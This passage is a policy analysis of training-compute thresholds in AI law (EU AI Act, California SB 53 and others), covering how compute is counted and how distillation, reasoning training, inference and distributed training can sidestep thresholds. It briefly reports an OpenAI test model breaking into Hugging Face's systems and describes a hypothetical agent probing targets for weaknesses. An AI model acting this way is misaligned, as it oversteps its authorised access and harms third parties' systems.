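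Model weights are harder to track after a sale than chips, which have a physical location and draw power that someone pays for. A buyer can copy weights in minutes and run them where the seller will never see them. A developer that hosts its own model can observe what customers ask it to do, and so can learn about misuse after the sale. This is a reason to put the weights of dangerous models on a control list and to rely on end-use controls for hosted access. Developers would then need a licence to export those weights, because they cannot monitor the buyer, but most remote access would not need one. The list entry would still need a threshold, and the exemption for published weights would remain its largest gap.

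## Setting a training-compute threshold and counting against it

The repealed US control on model weights covered only models trained with at least 10^26 operations, and several laws still use training-compute thresholds. Chipmakers publish the speed of their chips, but a developer has to work out a model's training compute itself, and the result depends on the method it chooses and which parts of development it counts.

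### The case for training compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) sets out the original detailed case for these thresholds. A model trained with more computation usually predicts its data more accurately, which tends to make it more capable. Developers can estimate the amount of computation before training because they have to reserve the chips in advance, while capability tests require a finished model and user counts require a released one. Outsiders, such as the cloud company that supplies the chips, can check the amount used. Computation is also expensive, so a high threshold spares small companies.

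Heim and Koessler add that a compute threshold is hard to circumvent, because a developer who uses less compute generally gets a weaker model. This relationship holds for a given architecture and training method. They treat better methods as gradual progress rather than circumvention, but a developer can adopt them in order to stay below a threshold.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued the same year that compute is a doubtful proxy for risk and that limits based on it could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler accept that some models above a limit will be harmless and some below it dangerous, so they recommend using compute only as an initial filter. Under their proposal, crossing the limit would lead to notification and testing, and the test results would determine which safeguards the developer needs.

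### The thresholds in law

One Nvidia A100 running at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. A cluster of 10,000 of these chips would take a little over five weeks to reach 10^25 operations, or about eleven weeks at half speed. Reaching 10^26 would take ten times as long.

| Rule | Threshold | Effect of crossing it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer had to notify the government, share safety test results and report how it protected the weights | Revoked in January 2025 |
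| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk | In force |
| European Commission guidelines (2025) | 10^23, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | The Commission normally treats the model as general-purpose | In use, but not binding |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | The developer must publish a report when it releases the model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents | In force since January 2026 |
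| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea's decree under its AI Basic Act | 10^26, plus conditions on technology and risk | The developer must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life | In force since January 2026 |

The heaviest duties in California and New York also depend on the developer's revenue. In South Korea, a model is covered only if it passes the 10^26 threshold, uses the most advanced technology, and poses a broad and serious risk to people's lives, safety or basic rights.

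The EU's lower threshold has a softer effect because a provider that meets it can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The provider must still notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) put the burden of proof on the provider, whose duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. A provider can't use its safeguards to argue that its model falls outside the category, since the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk and not as evidence that there is none.

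The Commission derived the threshold of 10^23 operations from the Act's preamble, which associates general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters. It estimated the compute used to train eight models of roughly that size and got results from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. The threshold corresponds only loosely to parameter count, since a model with 3.8 billion parameters fell below it, while one with 600 million, trained on eleven times as much text, exceeded it. A speech transcription program trained with 10^24 operations also exceeds the threshold, but under the exception for narrow models it is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well.

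### Two ways to count

A developer can count operations from the design of the model. For a large language model, the usual approximation is:

**training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

Predicting each token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. Only active parameters count, because some models contain many groups of parameters and use only a few of them for any one token.

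The other method starts from the hardware:

**training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation**

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run actually achieves, usually well below 100%.

DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The first method gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The same method gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the EU threshold, although the two companies trained their models on almost the same amount of text.

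The Commission's guidelines state the formula in terms of the *total* number of parameters and offer it only for "some dense" models, meaning those that use all their parameters at once. Applying it to V3, which isn't dense, would give a result 18 times too high. The hardware method can also go wrong. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours on H800s for the main training run. The Commission's worked examples assume 50% utilisation, but V3's token count implies that the chips ran at about 35% of their peak 16-bit speed. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the H800 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and the guidelines count every operation equally whatever its precision.

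| Calculation for DeepSeek-V3 | Result |
|---|---|
| Active parameters × tokens × 6 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| All parameters × tokens × 6 | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| Chip-hours at the 16-bit speed and 50% utilisation | 4.7 × 10^24 |
| Chip-hours at the 8-bit speed and 50% utilisation | 9.5 × 10^24 |

The last figure is just under the EU threshold, so the estimate for a slightly longer run with the same assumptions would have crossed it. A provider can choose either method, as long as it documents its assumptions and believes the estimate to be accurate within 30%. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith may therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The Commission could address this by asking any provider within 30% of the threshold to notify it.

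Training compute is harder for outsiders to estimate than Heim and Koessler's argument suggests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates the compute of secretive developers partly from benchmark scores, and in its tests this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave an estimate of 1.5 × 10^25, above the EU threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below it. A cloud company knows the chip-hours, but not necessarily the utilisation. A regulator therefore needs the developer's own records to get a reliable figure.

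### What goes into the total

For the 10^25 test, the guidelines generally count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes the main training run (pre-training), fine-tuning, and the training of any existing weights that the developer starts from or merges into the model. It also includes generating synthetic data (training material written by a model), unless the data are public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the computation used to generate all 100. For the 10^23 test, the Commission counts only the computation that directly updates the parameters.

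Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argued that the research linking compute to performance rests on pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% (14% in the largest case they knew of), and that developers would have to recount after every adjustment. The argument about size is now weaker. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented the model as having used about as much compute for reinforcement learning, which follows pre-training, as for pre-training itself, so counting only pre-training would have missed about half the total.

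By contrast, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends that developers count nearly everything a project uses, including abandoned versions, because they could otherwise move work into whichever activity is exempt.

| Activity | EU guidelines, for 10^25 | Casper and colleagues | Heim and Koessler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Count | Count | Count |
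| Fine-tuning to improve abilities | Count | Count | Leave out |
| Fine-tuning only to refuse criminal requests | Count | Leave out | Leave out |
| Generating private synthetic data | Count | Count | Leave out |
| Generating synthetic data, then publishing them | Leave out | Count if recent | Leave out |
| Abandoned versions and failed experiments | Mostly leave out | Count | Leave out |
| Safety testing | Leave out | Leave out | Leave out |

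The guidelines also leave out the training of a stronger model whose outputs a developer uses for distillation.

The oddest exemption is for published synthetic data. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 operations on training and another 4 × 10^24 on generating data, which is roughly what a model with 100 billion active parameters needs to write 20 trillion tokens. The total is 1.2 × 10^25, above the threshold. If the developer publishes the data, the guidelines appear to let it report only 8 × 10^24. The Commission's reason for the exemption is that public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data, but that reason doesn't apply to data the developer generated itself. This tactic is hypothetical, and it would give rivals a valuable dataset. A court might also reject it, because the Act's preamble mentions synthetic data generation with no exception for published data.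 Casper and colleagues propose closing the loophole by still counting any data the same developer had released within about six months.

California's law counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. It doesn't mention synthetic data, so the same model could have a lower compute total in California than in the EU.

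Under the guidelines, everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run begins counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 from V3, so the Commission would add the compute for both. A provider can therefore cross the threshold years after a release, and under the guidelines it should keep monitoring the total. Pre-training a new model from scratch resets the count, but it is the most expensive part of development.

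### Companies that modify a model

Many companies adapt a model that somebody else trained. The Act's preamble says that fine-tuning can produce a new model, but not when the company doing it becomes the provider. The Commission says this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

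A third of the training compute is about 1.1 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-V3 and about 1.3 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1 405B. The Commission made the limit relative because fine-tuning a large model takes more computation than fine-tuning a small one on the same text. It expected few companies to reach the limit at first. Companies that reach it have provider duties only for their own changes, but if the original model posed systemic risk, they must also notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties for such models.

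A company that cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of the relevant threshold as its cut-off instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. These substitutes are normally no higher than the cut-off based on the actual compute, and for V3 the substitute is 33 times lower. A small company may therefore become a provider sooner if it adapts a secretive developer's model than if it adapts a well-documented one.

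The relative limit is also oddly permissive for the largest models. A company could spend 1.2 × 10^25 operations on further training of Llama 3.1 405B and stay below a third of the original training compute. The same computation would make a new model presumptively risky if the company had trained it from scratch. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still find a significant change, but a company reading the guidelines would reasonably expect it not to.

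The guidelines also don't explain how to treat successive modifications. If one company adds 30% and a second company adds another 30% to the result, neither addition exceeds a third on its own. Casper and colleagues would treat companies that formally cooperate on a model as one developer. This would cover two subsidiaries of the same group, but not unrelated companies that improve a public model one after another.

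### Models kept in-house

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer that trains a model with 10^27 operations and never releases it may therefore have no duties under these rules. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, a model counts as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

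Under the guidelines, if a bank trains its own large model and uses it to decide on loans, the model is on the market even though no customer uses it directly. If a laboratory uses an unreleased model only to look for flaws in its own servers, the model is probably not on the market. The case is less clear if the laboratory uses the model to write the code for its public chatbot, because it could argue that the model is convenient but not essential. A company could also challenge the Commission's whole interpretation, since the Act defines making a model available as *supplying* it for distribution or use.

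In July 2026, an OpenAI model under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business news site, argues that the incident exposed a structural gap in the EU AI Act, because the Act's duties begin when a model goes on the market and this one was still in testing. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report this incident but that developers may not have to report future ones.

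If a developer builds an unreleased model on one already on sale, the Commission would probably treat the two as the same model, and the provider's duties would carry over. If the model comes from a new pre-training run, the developer has to notify the Commission before training if it expects to pass 10^25 operations and plans to sell the model, but apparently not if it plans to keep the model to itself. For the same number of operations, the company's plans decide whether the rule applies. Because plans can change, a dishonest developer could call a model internal until shortly before its release.

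California's law avoids part of this problem by covering models still in training. It requires the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of a model and to send summaries to the state. Huxiu points out that the main disclosure duties begin only when a developer deploys a model.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, test the models, and require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model. It can also fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before the duties began in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

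According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission plans to continue its technical talks with companies and to use its formal powers where those talks fall short. On 29 August it confirmed its first formal step, which Huxiu reports was to send requests for information, focused on systemic risk, to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A team of that size has to rely heavily on what providers tell it, including their own estimates of training compute.

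### How many models exceed each threshold

The most recent detailed counts date from 2025, so the current numbers are probably a good deal higher.

| Threshold | Estimate | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | At least 324 models | May 2025 |
| 10^25 | 33 models, and 22 more that might exceed it | Mid-2025 |
| 10^26 | About 30 notable models, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 | Projection for the start of 2027 |

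Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first known model above 10^26, and projects more than 200 such models by 2030. Kumar and Manning (2025) expect 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. Epoch AI leaves out models that developers never announced and counts all versions built on one pre-training run as a single model, much as the Commission does.

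The EU threshold was close to the frontier when legislators agreed on it in December 2023. Epoch AI puts GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, at about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, and the later Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26, or 50 times the threshold. The Act reserves the systemic-risk category for models that match the most advanced ones, so the presumption now covers many models that don't fit that description. Their providers can contest the presumption, but each case takes up the time of a small office.

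Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the training-compute threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review among the Commission's priorities for the year, but by early December the Commission did not appear to have changed the threshold.

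Raising the threshold would let the office concentrate on fewer companies. But developers keep getting more capability from each operation, which Heim and Koessler note is a reason to lower a threshold over time. A threshold of 10^26 would have excluded Llama 3.1 405B, which may be acceptable for a model from 2024. It would also exclude any new model that reaches the frontier with 5 × 10^25 operations, so whether the Commission can safely raise the threshold depends on how quickly it could identify such a model by other means.

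## How models gain capability without crossing a compute threshold

A training-compute threshold identifies the most capable models only while capability rises fairly steadily with compute. That was roughly the case when the EU drafted the AI Act. Pre-training then took 90–99% of a model's training compute, according to an article by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind staff. Developers now have several ways to make a model more capable with little extra training compute, or with computation that no threshold includes.

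Developers adopted nearly all of these methods to save money or improve performance. Caputo (2025) reports in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that several leading companies found the results of their largest pre-training runs disappointing, and that some researchers blamed a shortage of good text. The companies therefore looked for improvement elsewhere. The techniques are in everyday use, but no developer appears to have said that it chose one to stay under a threshold, so deliberate avoidance remains hypothetical.

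Existing rules already count the compute used by some of these methods. The table compares what counts toward a developer's compute total under the European Commission's guidelines and California's SB 53.

| Method | EU, for the 10^25 threshold | California, for the 10^26 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, including reasoning training | Includes it | Includes it |
| Starting from weights the developer trained earlier | Includes the earlier training | Includes the earlier training |
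| Expanding a trained model with new parameters | Includes both stages, but ignores the compute saved | Probably the same |
| Distillation, in which a "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher" | Includes the student's training and the generation of private data, but not the teacher's training | Includes the student's training, and does not mention the rest |
| Heavy computation when people use the model | Leaves it out | Leaves it out |
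| Training spread over many sites | Includes every site | Includes every site |
| Many copies working together | Leaves it out | Leaves it out |

### Fine-tuning and reasoning training

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, asked how much fine-tuning a developer needs to make a model better in general, not just more polished. Research on pre-training suggests that a model's prediction error falls roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. The paper treats a 2% fall in error as the smallest reliably detectable improvement, which requires 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the original compute, or 14.4% more.

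Pistillo and Villalobos proposed that fine-tuning should count towards a threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, whether in one step or several. They were responding to the 2023 US executive order, which did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. The EU and California now count all of it, so the proposal matters mostly for companies that modify somebody else's model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls the limit for such companies, one third of the original compute, high. Pistillo and Villalobos's formula supports that description, since a third more compute lowers the prediction error by about 4%, twice the improvement they considered detectable.

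However, the formula describes pre-training, and fine-tuning for particular abilities can achieve much more. Pistillo and Villalobos cite one method that greatly improved performance on later tasks with 0.1–1% of the pre-training compute.

Reasoning training is the most important recent example. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training reinforces the steps that led to correct answers, so the model learns to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI reports that an experimental version of DeepSeek's R1 scored 10% on a 2024 US mathematics competition before this training and 71% after it. The training used about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. By the formula above, spending that compute on more pre-training would have lowered the prediction error by less than 3%.

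OpenAI's o1 shows a similar jump over GPT-4o, the model it probably started from. The score on graduate-level science questions rose from 48% to 77%, and Epoch AI guesses that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Some of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer when it answers.

The thresholds count operations in reasoning training and pre-training equally, but reasoning training adds more capability per operation, so the total understates what the model can do. Compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months in 2025, which could not last once it made up a large share of the total. The extra capability per operation may also shrink as developers do more reasoning training. Ord (2025) notes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that xAI used about 10^26 operations on this stage for Grok 4 without an obvious leap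 in performance, though he considers this evidence inconclusive.

The European Commission leaves a smaller gap by not counting the compute used to train reward models toward a model's training compute total. Reward models are separate networks that score a model's answers during training, and OpenAI researchers partly credited them for a gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

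### Earlier weights and expanded models

A developer can also save compute by building on an earlier model instead of training from scratch. In "kickstarting", a new model learns partly by imitating one that is already trained, and may end up better than it. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an experiment in which the new model caught up with one trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps. In "reincarnation", a developer reuses what an earlier model learned by trial and error. This took 10 to 15 times less compute to match the earlier model and two to five times less to surpass it. These figures come from programs that play video games, and the savings for language models may be quite different.

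The EU's count of training compute already prevents a developer from simply training a model to 8 × 10^24 operations, stopping, and treating the next 8 × 10^24 as a new model. Kickstarting is harder to count because the new model copies the old model's behaviour, not its weights.

Model expansion puts the parameters of a small trained model inside a larger one, adds new untrained parameters, and continues the training. The larger model learns faster because part of it is already trained. In the studies Pistillo and Villalobos collected, expansion saved 20% to 76% of the compute. With a 76% saving, a model that would otherwise take 10^25 operations to train takes 2.4 × 10^24. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a lower EU threshold for expanded models, either 5 × 10^24 or, more cautiously, 2 × 10^24.

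A special threshold for one technique, such as expansion, seems a poor solution. The studies used small models, and ordinary progress soon produces savings of the same size. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, cites an estimate that pre-training methods become three times as efficient every year, a larger gain than a typical expansion provides. With separate thresholds, developers and regulators could also dispute which technique a developer had used. Regular reviews of the general threshold would account for expansion and other efficiency gains.

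### Distillation

A student model can learn from the text its teacher generates, or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next word, which contain more information. DistilBERT, an early example from 2019, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. In later experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos plotted, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones while using 60% less compute.

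Producing a distilled model takes computation to train the teacher, to generate examples with it, and to train the student. The EU doesn't count the teacher's training toward the student's total, though it is usually by far the largest of the three. Suppose a teacher with 100 billion active parameters writes 10 billion tokens for a student. At two operations per parameter per token, that takes 2 × 10^21 operations, or 0.02% of the EU threshold. The tokens are valuable because 10^25 or more operations went into training the teacher.

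Companies have a commercial reason to distil models, because small models are faster and cheaper to run. Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models partly on the outputs of a much larger one called Behemoth, and released them while Behemoth was still in training. A company that wanted to avoid the EU's duties could train a small model this way and never release the large one. The duties might then not apply to the large model because it was never on the market, or to the small one because its own training compute was below the threshold.

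Pistillo and Villalobos propose two fixes. One would cover any student whose teacher is above the threshold, even if the teacher is secret. The other would lower the threshold about tenfold for distilled models. The first would apply broadly. Microsoft trained its small phi-4 model partly on text written by GPT-4o, so if GPT-4o is above the threshold, Microsoft would take on a systemic-risk provider's duties for phi-4, although phi-4 is far from the frontier. Many developers also train on web pages that contain chatbot output without knowing which chatbot produced it.

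A narrower rule could add the teacher's compute to the student's total only when the same company or group controls both models. That company knows both totals and is the one that could hide a teacher. The rule would miss a company that distils a competitor's model, which the US government says has been happening.

### The US advisory and China's reply

In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. The agencies allege that, since at least late 2024, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have used millions of requests to extract billions of tokens from the models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

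The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they object to the scale at which the companies used it and to how they got access. They say the companies used a grey market of proxy services that hid where requests came from and bypassed regional restrictions. They also say distillation is the core of the companies' strategy and that it shortens development and reduces spending. They also consider DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data.

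China's Ministry of Commerce rejected US claims about AI distillation as groundless and without legal basis. A ministry spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral practice that American companies also use, accused Washington of a double standard, and promised countermeasures if it acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run newspaper Global Times).

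The two governments mostly disagree about whether this distillation was improper, since both accept the technique itself. The advisory is less convincing about how much distillation contributed to the companies' models. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train V3, although the later stages of training use far less text and good examples matter more there. The agencies also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Both came out after mid-2025, and the original V3 and R1 came out before then, so the agencies may mean later versions of V3 and R1.

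The advisory describes the companies' motives as cutting costs and catching up, and does not suggest that they wanted to stay under a compute threshold. American limits on chip sales give Chinese developers another reason to economise on compute. The effect on a threshold is the same whatever the motive. The agencies advise American companies to detect suspicious accounts, share information about them, and subtly alter the responses those accounts receive, none of which depends on compute. The teacher's owner is well placed to do this because it sees the requests, which a regulator adding up the student's training operations would not.

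### Inference compute

A model with the same weights performs better when given more computation as it runs. It can reason for longer, make many attempts and pick the best, or search through possible steps. DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search, while the best human players are in the low 3,000s. Without search, the same network was rated 3,055, about the level of a professional.

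For language models, Ord reports that ten times more inference compute can improve performance as much as three to ten times more pre-training, until the gains level off. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that, for most tasks, extra inference can reduce the training compute needed by a factor of at most about 100, which takes 100 to 1,000 times more inference. In mathematics and programming, a model can generate thousands of answers and a program can discard the wrong ones, so the reduction can reach a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, with 100,000 to a million times more inference. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations that performs like one trained with 10^27 when it uses 10,000 times more inference. This is optimistic for most tasks, based on Pistillo and Villalobos's estimates.

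DeepSeek's R1 is the usual real example. *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi's poster for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, puts R1's training at about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, roughly a third of the EU threshold, and notes that R1 matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. Inference explains only part of this, since R1 also had reasoning training and an efficient base model.

Adding inference compute to the training total would barely change it. V3 and R1 use about 7.4 × 10^10 operations to generate a token, so a million-token answer takes 7.4 × 10^16, about one 47-millionth of R1's training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos instead convert the extra inference into the training compute that would have produced the same gain. A model trained with 10^24 operations that used 1,000 times the normal inference would count as one trained with 10^26.

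The conversion needs a better definition of a normal request. The baseline for a model of that size is 10^11 operations per request, roughly what such a model needs to write a single token. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens would therefore count as a thousandfold increase, and almost every chatbot built on such a model would cross the threshold. A workable baseline would have to specify a task and a typical answer length, and it would need updating as typical answers grew longer.

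A developer would also be unlikely to rely on extra inference to avoid the law across its whole business, because it would pay the added cost on every request. That cost matters much less to someone who needs only a few very good answers. Ord gives the example of a person seeking help with a chemical weapon, who could spend 100,000 times more than usual on a handful of questions to a model that no threshold covers.

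Caparelli Piochi proposes that the rules cover inference. Providers would declare the largest reasoning budget that customers can set, test for dangerous abilities at that budget, and keep records of the reasoning in high-risk uses. These measures suit models that a provider hosts, but once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can run it with a larger budget than the developer tested. Even a test at a large budget can mislead, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), because a step limit or timeout can make performance seem to level off when it would have kept improving.

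Ord also considers a two-part threshold that would cover models pre-trained with more than 10^26 operations, and models pre-trained with more than about 10^24 that are then trained to use a lot of compute at inference. He worries that this would make the threshold less clear-cut. Since reasoning training is now common, the lower number would probably be the one that applied to most new models.

### Training across many sites

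Newer training methods let a developer train a model on chips spread across several sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then compresses the changes and averages them with those from the other sites. Ordinary internet connections may be enough to link the sites.

Developers have reasons to decentralize training apart from avoiding compute thresholds. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written soon after the veto of SB 1047 in 2024, points out that finding two gigawatts of power in each of five places is easier than finding ten in one. Universities and small companies could also pool spare chips.

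Splitting training across sites does not lower the total compute under either the EU or the California rule, since both count every operation wherever it happens. The total goes up, because the copies of the model diverge between exchanges and some of the work is wasted. The method makes training harder for others to detect, but a developer that used it to hide a covered model would be breaking the law rather than avoiding it by design.

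Splitting compute across data centres or cloud accounts could avoid rules that apply to each one separately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this "compute structuring", after the practice of splitting bank deposits to keep each one below a reporting limit. The US control on remote access to chips partly addresses this by counting linked data centres together.

Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, simulated a well-funded developer trying to hide from strict inspections. Each simulated site had an ordinary broadband connection and stayed below the lowest proposed registration limit.

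| Training compute, as if done at one site | Cost of the hardware | Compute a well-designed single-site run would need for the same quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The last column is the most relevant to how dangerous the model would be. Small sites have too little memory for a large model, so the developer trains a small one for longer than is efficient. Hidden training at 10^26 operations would cost $3.8 billion and produce a model about as good as one from a well-designed run of 2.1 × 10^25 operations, the estimated compute of GPT-4 from 2023. Rahman thinks this measure is too pessimistic when the excess training is modest, because developers often overtrain on purpose to make a model cheaper to run.

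The evidence comes from much smaller runs. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about a twentieth of the EU threshold. Rahman fitted the main efficiency estimates to experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, then extrapolated them to thousands of sites. He considers it a robust result that the thresholds can be crossed, but the precise figures above 10^26 operations very uncertain.

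Rahman expects the cost to deter developers for now. A hidden project could also run for up to two years, which gives colleagues time to report it and inspectors time to find it. He recommends registering chips, limiting the memory as well as the speed of unregistered clusters, and rewarding whistleblowers. He doubts that monitoring internet traffic would help much, since each site would send no more data than a busy household.

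### Many copies working together

Suppose a laboratory sets 10,000 copies of a model to work on one unsolved mathematics problem for four days. Together they do as much work as one copy would do in more than a hundred years. If some copies try different approaches while others check the results, they may find a proof that a single copy would be very unlikely to reach. The model's training compute has not changed, because nobody has retrained it. The ability depends on the whole arrangement, including the number of copies and how they divide the work.

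Caparelli Piochi describes another, more dangerous hypothetical case. A model trained below the compute threshold stays under the danger level when evaluators test it alone with a normal reasoning budget. Once a developer lets it run code and search the web, it can repeatedly look for weak points in a target, try out attacks and read about newly disclosed flaws.

Products already in use show the same effect on a smaller scale. Anthropic's Claude Code connects a model to a programmer's files and tools, and OpenAI's o3 does much better on some tests with tools than without them. In both cases the extra ability comes from the system's design, and the total training compute stays the same.

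Neither of the AI Act's main categories is a good fit for a team of agents that proves theorems. The model's training compute stays the same however many copies run, and the team has no listed purpose, so the rule on split architectures does not help either. Caputo observed in early 2025 that the Act's use of the word "model" was becoming a weakness as systems and agents became important sources of risk.

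Caparelli Piochi argues that agents' combined inference compute can far exceed training compute. That is plausible over a product's lifetime but not for a single project. If each of the 10,000 copies in the mathematics example wrote 50 tokens a second on a model with 100 billion active parameters, the four days of work would take about 3.5 × 10^22 operations, less than 1% of the EU threshold. A drafter could require notice when one customer uses that much in a few days, but a company translating a large archive would trigger the rule too, because the number of operations doesn't show whether 10,000 agents are working on one problem or on separate jobs.

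### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds can accept nearly all of this, because an initial filter like the one Heim and Koessler proposed can work even if it ranks models badly. The largest developers also use reasoning training, distillation and heavy inference, and they start from the largest models. Epoch AI expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing where compute spending is highest, and adds that compute can be compared between companies. Ord sees no need to abandon thresholds either, though he would assess models with as much inference as people will actually use.

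The defence is stronger for the EU's threshold than for California's. Rahman's table of published estimates puts GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, at 6.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's. If that estimate is right, California's threshold, which was meant to catch only the most advanced models, missed one of them. GPT-5 would not be a "frontier model", but OpenAI might still be covered as a "frontier developer", which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as a company that has trained, or started training, any model above the threshold.

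How much a missed model matters depends on what the rule is for. If regulators want early warning of new dangers, a threshold at the right level should work, because the first model with a new ability will probably be large. If they want to keep a known danger from spreading, later models trained with less compute matter as much as the first. R1 appeared about four months after OpenAI announced o1. It was trained with a third of the compute specified in the EU threshold, and its weights were downloadable. A compute filter did not flag it, although by then regulators could have known from o1 roughly what to expect.

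Incentives also partly support the defenders of compute thresholds. A leading developer that used less compute to avoid the legal duties would risk falling behind its rivals, and complying costs little compared with training. Avoidance makes more sense for a company whose next model would be just above the threshold, say at 1.2 × 10^25 operations. It could get below the threshold with little loss by distilling slightly more or expanding an older model. Such a model is unlikely to be the first with any dangerous ability.

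Caputo's argument is the most serious long-run problem for this defence. Regulators can work with a rough filter while a few well-known companies lead the field, because they would notice a new flagship model however much compute it used. If smaller companies can reach the frontier with better methods and more inference, regulators will need the filter to find models they have never heard of, and those models are the most likely to fall below the threshold.

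## Capability tests, official designation and company size as triggers

A regulator that wants to cover capable models trained with little compute can test models, officially designate particular ones, or regulate the companies that build them. The EU AI Act provides for tests and official designation alongside its compute threshold. California's SB 53 combines its compute threshold with a condition on company revenue.

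### The EU test for high-impact capabilities

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations only creates a presumption, so a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations also poses systemic risk under Article 51 if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. Its provider must then notify the Commission.

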